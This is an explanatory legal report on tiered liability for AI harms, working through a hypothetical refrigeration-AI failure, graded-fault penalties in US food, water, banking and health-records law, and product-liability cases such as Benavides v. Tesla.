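# Tiered Liability for AI: A Simple Base Duty with Higher Penalties for Recklessness and Intent

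## What is tiered liability, and what must be proved at each tier?

Tiered liability makes the penalty for breaching a legal rule depend on how blameworthy the defendant was. The base tier is a duty whose breach a court can establish from a few observable facts, without asking what anyone was thinking. One or more aggravated tiers carry heavier penalties and require proof of recklessness, knowledge or intent. Lawyers call the state of mind that an offence requires its mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". US pollution law already has roughly this structure. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Basic Information on Enforcement*, a crime requires some degree of intent but a civil violation does not.

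The usual question about liability for harm from AI systems is whether it should be strict or depend on fault. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, raised this question in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) but left the answer to courts, agencies and legislatures. A tiered rule would use both, at different tiers.

### One accident, five states of mind

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an AI system that runs the refrigeration in warehouses. One night a sensor breaks in a fish wholesaler's cold store. The system treats the false reading as a sign of frost and shuts down the compressors, and by morning $400,000 of stock has spoiled. How much the company owes may depend on what happened at the company beforehand, even though the wholesaler's loss is the same regardless.

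Suppose nobody at the company could have known about the flaw, because it appears only under a combination of conditions that no test then in use would have produced. The company then pays only under strict liability, which is liability for a breach or a harm whether or not the defendant was careful. The wholesaler does not have to prove carelessness, but still has a lot to prove. For product liability, a common example of strict liability, the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists these elements: the defendant sold the product and sells such products commercially; the product was defective when sold; the claimant was injured; and the defect caused the injury.

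Now suppose the company should have known, because other makers routinely test their systems with a broken sensor and this company never did. This is negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The wholesaler must show that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. To prove causation, the wholesaler must show that the fish would not have spoiled if the company had run the test, and that the company could reasonably have anticipated this sort of loss.

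Courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and the breach of a protective statute as powerful or even conclusive evidence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build such a system at all.

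In the next version, an engineer did run the broken-sensor test. The compressors shut down in one trial out of 40, and she reported this in a memo. The head of product read it and released the system anyway, to catch the start of the fishing season. This was reckless because the head of product was aware of a serious and unjustified risk and went ahead. Many US states have taken their definition of recklessness from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template for criminal statutes. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do.

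Only awareness separates recklessness from negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) gives the example of a customer who puts a glass on the ledge of a rooftop restaurant, and it falls on someone below. The customer was reckless if he was aware of a substantial risk that this would happen, and negligent if the risk never occurred to him but would have occurred to a reasonable person.

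If the system had failed in every trial, and sensors of this make seldom lasted a year, the head of product would have known when he released it that some customer was practically certain to lose stock, which the Code calls "knowledge". If he had instead sent the wholesaler a faulty update because the wholesaler was leaving for a rival and he wanted its fish to rot, he would have acted with intent, which the Code calls "purpose".

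Drafters need to be careful with "knowingly", because the Code defines knowledge of a fact differently from knowledge of a result. A person knows of a fact, such as a flaw, if he is aware that it exists or that it is highly probable, unless he actually believes it does not exist. He knows a result only if he is aware that it is practically certain. So the head of product who read about one failure in 40 knew of the flaw but was only reckless about the fish. A statute against knowingly releasing a system with a shutdown fault would cover him, while a statute against knowingly destroying stock would not. Pollution law uses the standard for facts, since the EPA takes a "knowing violation" to mean awareness of the facts that make up the violation.

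Awareness is mostly proved from circumstantial evidence. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), a prisoner sued officials who had failed to prevent an assault. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an official must actually have been aware of the risk to be liable, but that a jury may infer awareness if the danger was obvious, or if it was well documented and the official must have seen the information. The official can still try to persuade the jury that he did not notice the danger, however obvious. But he does not escape liability by refusing to check what he strongly suspects.

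The justices also pointed out that "reckless" has a looser meaning in civil law, where it covers risks so obvious that the defendant should have known of them. If a statute doesn't define the word, the parties are likely to dispute which meaning applies. The aggravated tier in the AI proposal uses the criminal-law meaning, which requires actual awareness of the risk.

### How sure the court must be

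The standard of proof is separate from the level of fault. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished three standards by how each allocates the risk of error. In an ordinary suit over money, the claimant must show the claim is more likely true than not, and the two sides bear the risk about equally. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so society bears nearly all the risk and accepts that some guilty people will go free. Some jurisdictions require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for accusations such as fraud, where a wrong finding damages the defendant's reputation as well as their finances. The justices acknowledged that they had no studies of how jurors apply these standards, and suspected that jurors understand the intermediate one least.

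A legislature can combine fault levels and standards of proof in unexpected ways. The prisoner in *Farmer* had to prove subjective recklessness in a civil suit. Conversely, *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021) describes "public welfare" crimes, typically involving explosives or toxic substances, that require no guilty mind. But when a statute doesn't mention mens rea, judges consider the severity of the penalty, among other things, before concluding that the legislature meant not to require it.

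### What the defendant pays, and to whom

Compensatory damages repay the victim for a loss, here $400,000 for the fish. A civil penalty is money the defendant pays the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. The EPA designs its civil penalties to take back what the violator gained by not complying, plus an amount based on the seriousness of the violation. Under that approach, the refrigeration company would first lose what it saved by skipping the test.

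Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish and deter serious misconduct. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or ratified the wrong. If the engineer had never sent her memo, her awareness alone would not expose the company to punitive damages in California.

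A criminal conviction can lead to a fine, restitution to the people harmed or, for individuals, prison. The EPA regards prison as the main difference between criminal and civil law. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws* notes that prosecution is generally reserved for violations with a particular degree of intent.

### Two kinds of base duty

A base duty can attach to conduct or to harm. A conduct-based duty requires a company to do something definite, such as file a report or run a test, and the company breaches it by not doing so. If the law had required a broken-sensor test, the company that skipped it would have been in breach on the day of release, before any fish in the cold store thawed. The regulator would need to prove only the release date and the absence of a test record. It would not have to prove what caused the harm, which matters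 with AI because, as the NTIA observed, people who suffer harm may struggle to show, or even notice, that an AI system was involved.

Under a harm-based duty, a company owes nothing until its AI causes harm, and then it must pay regardless of how many tests it ran. This duty covers failures that legislators didn't anticipate, but it applies only after the damage is done and requires proof of what caused it.

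Some conduct-based duties are hard to prove. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the law scholar Kevin Frazier objected to phrases such as "reasonable protections" and "unreasonable risk" in state AI bills because key questions about their meaning were unresolved. A duty worded this way requires the same argument over what was reasonable as a negligence case, so it cannot serve as a base tier in the strict sense.

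The higher tiers apply only to someone who has breached the base duty, so the conduct that duty requires also determines who can face the higher penalties. If the duty is only to run a broken-sensor test, the head of product who ignored the memo has not breached it, since his engineer ran the test. He would escape liability, while someone who carelessly skipped the test would be liable despite being less blameworthy. To cover him, the duty would have to be to report failed tests, or to hold the release until the system passes.

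### What can raise the penalty

The defendant's state of mind defines an aggravated tier, but statutes and courts also increase penalties on other grounds. One is the size or kind of harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a case included in Oregon State University's *Substantive Due Process*, the Supreme Court told judges reviewing punitive awards to consider whether the harm was physical or only economic, as well as whether the defendant recklessly disregarded other people's safety. Penalties can also rise for repeat violations. New York's RAISE bill, as Frazier described it in AI Frontiers in June 2025, set a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A law can also increase the penalty for failure to cure, which means that the company was notified of a breach and did not fix it in time.

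A regulator can prove repetition or failure to cure from its own files, without evidence of what anyone thought. A law that graded its penalties only on those grounds would not be tiered liability in the proposal's sense. In practice, those grounds overlap somewhat with recklessness. A company that has received written notice of a problem can hardly claim it was unaware of it, so failure to cure may help prove recklessness.

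### The proposal and its three rivals

Under the proposal, a company that breaches the base duty owes a moderate penalty on proof of the breach alone. It owes a heavier penalty if the state or the claimant also proves recklessness, knowledge or intent. If they can't, the company still owes the base penalty. As in the American Law Institute's Code, proof of intent also satisfies a requirement of knowledge or recklessness, and proof of knowledge also satisfies a requirement of recklessness.

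The drafters must still decide whether conduct or harm triggers liability, and whether injured people get a private right of action, meaning they can sue under the statute themselves. They could also soften the base tier with a due diligence defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability by proving that it took all reasonable care.

Each rival approach uses a single standard. One is strict liability alone, and a recent example is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group. The bill would make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, liable for all catastrophic harm from those models "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". According to the institute's summary, the bill also keeps existing negligence and product liability claims and adds civil penalties, so it is not a pure example.

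A negligence-only rule is close to the default in the United States. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that AI developers there owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. If liability instead required recklessness or intent, a defendant who was unaware of the risk would not be liable, even if they were careless not to know about it. *Farmer* set that threshold for prison officials.

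Here is how the four designs, in their pure forms, would treat the spoiled fish, assuming the tiered rule has a harm-based duty at the bottom.

| What the company's managers knew | Strict liability alone | Negligence alone | Recklessness or intent alone | Tiered rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could not have known of the flaw | Pays | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Base penalty |
| Should have known | Pays | Pays | Pays nothing | Base penalty |
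| Knew of a serious risk and went ahead | Pays | Pays | Pays | Heavier penalty |
| Knew that a loss was practically certain | Pays | Pays | Pays | Heavier penalty |
| Meant to spoil the stock | Pays | Pays | Pays | Heavier penalty |

Under each single standard, everyone marked "pays" owes the same amount, so under pure strict liability the saboteur would pay no more than the company that could not have known.

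Three tests help in choosing between these designs. Deterrence is how much more care a rule leads companies to take before anything goes wrong. Enforcement cost is what regulators, courts and claimants must spend to prove each tier. Coverage is the share of harms and actors that a rule reaches. Election interference, for instance, may leave nobody with an injury to sue over, and a catastrophe may cost more than the company that caused it is worth, leaving the company judgment-proof (unable to pay what the court orders).

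## How do criminal and regulatory laws outside AI grade offences by state of mind?

Many American criminal codes borrow their grading of offences from the Model Penal Code, which sets out four levels of culpability in section 2.02: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. For example, the Code treats a purposeful or knowing killing as murder, a reckless killing as manslaughter and a negligent killing as negligent homicide. Although the harm is the same, the longest ordinary sentence drops from life for murder to ten years for manslaughter and five for negligent homicide.

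Negligence is harder to prove under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code than in a civil suit. The Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so a lapse that would cost a company damages would not necessarily be a crime.

Legislators often forget to specify a state of mind, and a court applying the Code then treats recklessness as the minimum. Where the grade of an offence depends on state of mind, the least culpable state of mind proved for any element sets the grade. The head of product in the refrigeration case knew of the flaw but was only reckless about the loss of the fish. If a statute punished releasing a flawed system that destroys goods, and graded knowing offenders higher than reckless ones, he would get the lower grade. Drafters who want knowledge of the flaw to be enough for the top tier have to write that in.

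The Code also allows offences without fault, but section 2.05 classes them as "violations", which are not crimes and carry fines rather than prison. If a statute outside the Code punishes people regardless of fault, and the prosecutor relies on that, the conviction counts only as a violation. If the prosecutor instead proves at least negligence, the offence keeps its normal grade and sentence. New Hampshire enacted a version of this tiered rule. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a felony or misdemeanour requires one of the four states of mind and a violation requires none.

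Congress never adopted the Code, and federal regulatory statutes combine fault and penalty more freely. Agencies must normally raise their civil penalties each year with inflation. For 2026, the White House budget office (OMB) had them keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had stopped officials from producing the October 2025 price data. The Federal Reserve (2026) confirmed in July that its own maximums would not rise.

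### Food and drugs

Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, anyone who ships adulterated or misbranded food or drugs across state lines commits a misdemeanour, regardless of what they knew. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. If the offender intended to defraud or mislead, the offence becomes a felony, and the maximum rises to three years and $10,000. The same increase applies to anyone who already has a final conviction under the same penalty section, even if the new offence was an innocent mistake.

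Judges can impose higher fines than these. A general provision, the U.S. Code's *Sentence of fine*, sets the maximum at the greatest of several amounts. For an individual, that maximum is at least $100,000 for this misdemeanour, or $250,000 if someone died, and at least $250,000 for the felony.

Congress has since added a much higher penalty tier for drugs. A person who knowingly and intentionally adulterates a drug in a way that has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

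It also eased liability at the lowest tier for people who had little control over the goods. A dealer who received and delivered a bad product in good faith is exempt from the misdemeanour penalties, unless he refuses to tell inspectors who supplied it. A dealer with a signed guaranty from a US supplier can also be exempt.

Some of the act's civil penalties rise with delay instead of fault, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can prove the delay from the date of its written notice. A drug company that keeps breaching certain safety requirements after that notice owes up to $377,701 for the first 30 days. The amount then doubles every 30 days, up to $1,510,803 per period and about $15.1 million in one proceeding, at the rates in HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026).

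### Water pollution

The Clean Water Act comes closest to a full set of tiers. Its base tier, set out in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters*, is a civil penalty for anyone who breaches the act or a discharge permit. Violators are liable regardless of fault, although the judge considers good-faith efforts to comply when setting the amount. Congress set the maximum at $25,000 a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have raised it to $68,445, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

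There are three criminal tiers above this. A negligent violation can bring a year in prison and a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 a day. A knowing violation can bring three years and $5,000 to $50,000 a day. The top offence is "knowing endangerment", a knowing violation by someone who also knows that it puts another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 for an individual, and a fine of up to $1 million for an organisation. There is no separate tier for recklessness, so a polluter who consciously risks a leak but does not know of one fits most easily under negligence.

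Some courts have read "negligently" here as ordinary carelessness, rather than the gross deviation the Code requires. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a backhoe operator on an Alaskan railway project struck an oil pipeline, and oil ran into the Skagway River. Edward Hanousek, who supervised the project, was at home at the time. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction and a sentence that included six months in prison.

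By contrast, Congress set unusually strict rules for proving knowing endangerment. Prosecutors must show what an individual defendant actually knew or believed, and they cannot attribute a colleague's knowledge to him. They can use circumstantial evidence, including evidence that he took steps to avoid learning the facts.

Inflation has also put the fines out of order. The annual adjustment applies only to civil penalties, so the maximum for a day's breach without fault ($68,445) is now higher than the act's own maximum fine for a day's knowing breach ($50,000). The general fines provision mostly fixes this by allowing a fine of $250,000 for an individual's felony. But a tiered law should index every tier, or set the higher tiers as multiples of the lowest.

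### Banks

Bank regulators use three tiers of civil penalties. In the lowest, a bank or insider who violates any law, regulation, final order or written agreement with the regulator owes up to $5,000 a day, according to the statute as published by the Federal Reserve. The maximum is now $12,567 a day, according to the *Notice of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025) from the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits.

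The middle tier allows a penalty of up to $62,829 a day and requires two findings. The first is that the offender committed a violation, breached a fiduciary duty, or recklessly engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice". The second is that the conduct was part of a pattern of misconduct, caused the bank more than a minimal loss, or brought the offender a gain. An innocent violation can therefore reach the middle tier if the offender profited from it.

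The top tier applies when an offender knowingly commits misconduct and knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain. The maximum penalty is $2,513,215 a day, 200 times the base amount. For a bank, the maximum is 1 percent of total assets if that is lower, as it is for banks with less than about $251 million in assets.

The lowest tier does not cover an "unsafe or unsound practice". A bank pays without fault for breaking a definite rule, but it pays for breaching this vague standard only if it was at least reckless. The same structure could solve a problem in the refrigeration case, where the head of product ignored a failed test but had not breached a duty that only required running one. A statute could penalise a missing test without proof of fault, and penalise the release of a dangerous system only if the release was reckless.

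### Health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how hospitals, insurers and their contractors handle patient information. The eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* sets four tiers of penalties. In the lowest, the organisation did not know of the violation and would not have known with reasonable diligence. In the next, "reasonable cause", it knew or should have known but did not act with "willful neglect", which means a conscious, intentional failure or reckless indifference to the duty to comply. The upper two tiers both require willful neglect and differ in whether the organisation corrected the violation within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it.

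These tiers concern awareness of the legal violation, whereas the Model Penal Code's concern awareness of facts and risks, generally regardless of whether the offender knew the law. A hospital that understood the danger but honestly misread an obscure rule might be reckless under the Code without being guilty of willful neglect.

The HIPAA tiers differ mainly in their minimum penalty. According to the trade publication HIPAA Journal, the minimums for the first three tiers are $145, $1,461 and $14,602 per violation, but the maximum for each is $73,011. The software company Prospyr's *HHS raises HIPAA violation penalties effective January 28 2026* gives $73,011 as the minimum for uncorrected willful neglect. Because the first three ranges overlap, a hospital that could not have known of a violation could be fined more than one that was reckless. Every tier also has the same yearly cap for identical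 violations, $2,190,294, although the health department announced in 2019 that it would apply lower yearly caps to the three less serious tiers.

An organisation pays no penalty if it shows that the breach was not due to willful neglect and that it corrected the problem within 30 days, or any longer period the department allows.

### The four laws side by side

The table gives maximum penalties for a first offence. Criminal fines are for individuals unless otherwise noted, and they can be higher where the general provision allows a fine of twice the gain or loss.

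| Law and tier | What the government must prove | Standard of proof | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food and drugs: misdemeanour | A violation | Beyond reasonable doubt | 1 year; $100,000, or $250,000 if someone died |
| Food and drugs: felony | A violation, plus intent to defraud or mislead, or an earlier conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | 3 years; $250,000 |
| Food and drugs: dangerous adulteration of a drug | Knowing and intentional adulteration, with a reasonable probability of death or serious harm | Beyond reasonable doubt | 20 years; $1 million |
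| Clean water: civil | A violation | More likely than not | $68,445 a day |
| Clean water: negligent | A negligent violation | Beyond reasonable doubt | 1 year; $25,000 a day or, if greater, $100,000 |
| Clean water: knowing | A knowing violation | Beyond reasonable doubt | 3 years; $50,000 a day or, if greater, $250,000 |
| Clean water: knowing endangerment | A knowing violation and knowledge of imminent danger to a person | Beyond reasonable doubt | 15 years; $250,000 ($1 million for an organisation) |
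| Banks: first tier | A violation | More likely than not | $12,567 a day |
| Banks: second tier | A violation, reckless unsafe practice or breach of fiduciary duty, plus a pattern, loss or gain | More likely than not | $62,829 a day |
| Banks: third tier | Knowing misconduct that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss or gain | More likely than not | $2,513,215 a day, or 1% of a bank's assets if lower |
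| HIPAA: did not know | A violation | More likely than not | $73,011 per violation |
| HIPAA: reasonable cause | The organisation knew or should have known | More likely than not | $73,011 per violation |
| HIPAA: willful neglect, corrected | Conscious failure or reckless indifference | More likely than not | $73,011 per violation |
| HIPAA: willful neglect, not corrected | The same, with no correction in 30 days | More likely than not | $2,190,294 a year for identical violations |

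Only the Clean Water Act raises the standard of proof along with the level of fault. Bank regulators can seek 200 times the base penalty under the same standard of proof. They start by sending a written notice, and if the bank does not ask for a hearing within 20 days, the penalty becomes final and the bank cannot appeal.

Few figures show how often agencies use the top tiers, and those available do not separate the tiers well. The health department reported that between 2003 and October 2024 it received more than 370,000 HIPAA complaints and settled or imposed a civil penalty in 152 cases. One case was against Cignet Health, a Maryland provider that refused 41 patients their records and then ignored investigators. In 2011 the department fined it $4.3 million, including $3 million for willful neglect of its duty to cooperate. The EPA concluded about 1,850 civil cases and charged 121 criminal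 defendants in the 2024 fiscal year, across all its statutes. Criminal charges are the exception, but we cannot tell from these totals whether that is because few polluters act knowingly or because knowledge is hard to prove.

### Executives who did not know

The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) that an executive can be guilty of violating the food and drug act even if he knew nothing about the violation, a question the act's wording does not settle. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were misbranded and one was adulterated. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that Congress had put the risk on people "standing in responsible relation to a public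 danger" because they could at least find out about the danger, while consumers could not.

*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a far larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1971 FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to Park. He asked his staff, who assured him that the local vice-president was dealing with it. Inspectors came back in March 1972 and still found contaminated food. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

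The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he knew about the rodents. An executive can raise the defence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation if he produces some evidence of it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

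The defence rarely helps, because courts expect a great deal of foresight. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), birds had contaminated food in a Honolulu warehouse. The company argued that it had ordered materials for a wire cage to keep them out. The Ninth Circuit rejected the defence because a cage was an obvious solution that the company could have adopted sooner.

Whether *Park* really dispenses with fault is debatable. Justice Stewart read the majority's test as a form of negligence and agreed with it, but dissented because the trial judge had not explained it to the jury. On his reading, a careless executive can be convicted more easily than under an ordinary criminal statute, but an executive who did everything that could be expected cannot be convicted.

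Prosecutors also cannot use the doctrine to prove knowledge where a statute requires it. The Clean Water Act's criminal provisions cover "any responsible corporate officer", but they still require negligence or knowledge. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson* (1991), a hazardous-waste case, the First Circuit held that an officer's position could not substitute for proof of the knowledge that the offence required. *Park* can therefore make executives liable under a base tier, but it is of little use for the aggravated tiers.

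### Canada's middle category

In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada sorted offences into three categories and found a middle ground between punishing the blameless and requiring proof of a guilty mind. The city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company's dump polluted a creek and a river. Prosecutors had charged the city with causing or permitting the pollution.

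Canadian law sorts offences into three categories. For true crimes, the prosecution must prove mens rea. For "strict liability" offences, it need only prove the act, but the defendant can avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that, if true, would have made the act innocent. The name is confusing, because care is a defence. For "absolute liability" offences, the prosecution need only prove the act, and the defendant's care is irrelevant.

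Justice Dickson put most public welfare offences, such as pollution offences, in the middle category unless the legislature clearly chose otherwise. He doubted the usual argument that absolute liability makes people more careful. He knew of no evidence for it, and asked why anyone already taking every reasonable precaution would take more. He put the burden of proving reasonable care on the defendant because the defendant usually has the evidence. For example, a prosecutor can show that a company's waste reached a river without knowing how the company inspected its pipes.

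The US food and drug act contains a narrower version, with a higher standard of proof. If a court convicts a drug company's sales representative of illegally trading in free samples, the company can owe a civil penalty, and the maximum rises steeply from the third conviction within ten years. A conviction does not count against the company if clear and convincing evidence shows that it diligently ran an independent audit system and still could not reasonably have detected the offence. The company cannot use this defence if the representative was a supervisor.

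### Is it unjust to punish the blameless?

The main objection to a base tier that requires no fault is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that the state should punish only those who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. In 1962, the law professor Herbert Packer argued that punishment without fault is also pointless, because people who do not know what makes their conduct criminal are not weighing whether to commit a crime.

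In *Dotterweich*, Frankfurter replied that someone must bear the risk, and a dealer can do more about it than a consumer can. This is a good reason to make the dealer pay for the harm but a weaker reason to convict him, because compensation would shift the loss without declaring him a criminal.

Another reply is that the penalties are small, as they were for Park, who paid $250 in all. But a daily penalty can grow large when nobody notices the breach. At the Clean Water Act's maximum rate, a leak that goes undetected for 30 days exposes a careful company to just over $2 million. A judge may well reduce that for good faith, but the company has no right to a reduction.

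A conviction that brings only a small sentence can also have large consequences outside the criminal case. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty, as responsible officers, to the food and drug misdemeanour over the misbranding of the painkiller OxyContin. They paid $34.5 million between them, and the health department barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years. A federal appeals court later held that the department had not justified the length of the ban, but accepted that this kind of misdemeanour could lead to a ban.

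Ruling out prison is a better safeguard, and the Model Penal Code does so for offences without fault. Canada's constitution requires it. In a 1985 case about driving while suspended, the Supreme Court of Canada held that British Columbia could not combine absolute liability with imprisonment. The American food and drug act has no such limit. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran the Iowa producer Quality Egg, pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The case shows that prosecutors can obtain a prison sentence without proving knowledge to a jury. It does not show that courts will jail an executive who took every precaution, because the trial judge found that the DeCosters knew or should have known of the risk.

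A due diligence defence answers the objection most directly, because a company that proves its care pays nothing. But the court must then decide whether the company took reasonable care, the dispute a simple base tier was supposed to avoid. The regulator still benefits because it doesn't have to prove carelessness. The defence also favours companies that keep thorough records over small ones that were just as careful but wrote less down. In 2023 the EU's highest court went further for data protection fines, allowing them only for intentional or negligent breaches.

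HIPAA's 30-day defence is easier to apply, since it depends mostly on when the organisation should have discovered the problem and when it fixed it. It suits problems such as a missing report or an outdated procedure. It makes less sense where the damage is permanent, because repairing a hospital's security within a month does not make leaked records private again.

Another way to limit liability without fault is to restrict it to dangers people can be expected to know about. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes this for people who use AI agents and for workers those agents hire, while reserving intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an agent's guardrails. This would give users fair warning, but courts would have to decide which risks were common knowledge, which is close to asking what a reasonable person would have known.

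The objection also depends on whom the law punishes and whether it calls the penalty criminal or civil. Hart and Packer were writing about criminal punishment. A civil penalty on a company carries little stigma and takes away no one's liberty, although shareholders pay for it. In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court treated a bank regulator's fines on three bankers as civil, partly because the regulator could impose them regardless of state of mind. The government could therefore also prosecute the bankers for the same conduct. A base tier of such civil penalties is much easier to defend than the food and drug misdemeanour, provided the legislature caps the daily total and exempts individuals who were not at fault.

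## How does product liability combine a no-fault base with punitive damages?

American product liability already has two tiers. Under the base duty, which is triggered by harm, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. If the maker consciously disregarded people's safety, a jury can add punitive damages.

In practice the base tier is less strict than it sounds, and people harmed by software have particular trouble using the strict part.

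### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The claimant has to show that the item departed from the design and that the departure caused the injury. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so it affects every unit. A warning defect is a failure by the maker to adequately tell users about a danger.

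Liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects. A court can compare a cracked bottle with a sound one, but a bad design has no sound specimen, so the court has to consider what the maker could reasonably have done instead. The American Law Institute publishes summaries of tort law that courts often follow. Its 1965 version made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken all possible care. The 1998 version kept that rule for manufacturing defects but limited design and warning claims to foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. Under the 1998 version, the refrigeration company would probably owe the fish wholesaler nothing, because no test could have revealed the flaw.

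In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes product liability as a mixture of stricter rules and rules more like negligence. He thinks even the stricter rules mostly work by treating an accident as conclusive evidence that the maker was careless.

Software rarely has manufacturing defects, because every copy is the same. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and that experts had not yet worked out how to classify them. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida dismissed this claim in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) because nothing suggested that the car's Autopilot differed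 from what Tesla had intended. A corrupted copy of a program might still have a manufacturing defect, but a program that works as its developers intended does not, even if the results are terrible.

The plaintiffs' warning claim survived on reasoning that would fit a negligence case. Bloom listed factors for judging a warning, including how dangerous the product is, how burdensome a warning would be and how likely it is to reach users. She acknowledged having used these factors before for negligence claims and said they applied equally to strict liability. Messages on the car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so she classed them as instructions, not warnings. The owner's manual did mention death, but the driver had not read it. An expert for the plaintiffs said the manual was hard to access on the touchscreen, and Bloom left the question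 to the jury.

### What it costs to prove a safer design

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

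Economists would write the risk-utility test as an inequality. A design is defective if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where B is the full cost of the alternative, including any loss of usefulness, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of an accident under the existing and alternative designs, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Judge Learned Hand used much the same formula in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent.

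Suppose a second temperature sensor would cost $2,000 per cold store over the life of the refrigeration system and cut the chance of losing $400,000 of stock from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected saving is 1.5 percent of $400,000, or $6,000, which is more than the sensor costs, so the design without it is defective. If the sensor cut the chance only to 1.6 percent, the expected saving would be $1,600 and the design would pass. The wholesaler's case therefore depends on two failure rates, and quite possibly only the company has measured either.

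*Benavides* arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. He had pressed the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles an hour when the cruise control would have held it at 45. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She was killed and he was seriously injured. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake.

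The plaintiffs proposed several safer designs. They said Tesla could have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not meant for, or monitored their attention more closely. They cited General Motors' Super Cruise system, which already worked only on approved roads, as evidence that this was feasible. Tesla replied that industry guidance in 2019 left the choice of road to the driver, and that no car then on sale would have stopped in time. Business groups later supported Tesla in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), adding that braking for objects outside the lane can itself be dangerous, because a car that brakes for phantom hazards may get hit from behind.

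Florida requires expert testimony for design defects under either test. The plaintiffs hired a crash expert, Alan Moore, and an automation expert, Mary Cummings, and Tesla tried to exclude both. Judge Bloom excluded two of Moore's opinions in a 98-page order on this and Tesla's other objections. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because she could not see from outside how the systems depended on each other. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that an independent researcher had to recover crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. The judge later sanctioned Tesla for its conduct.

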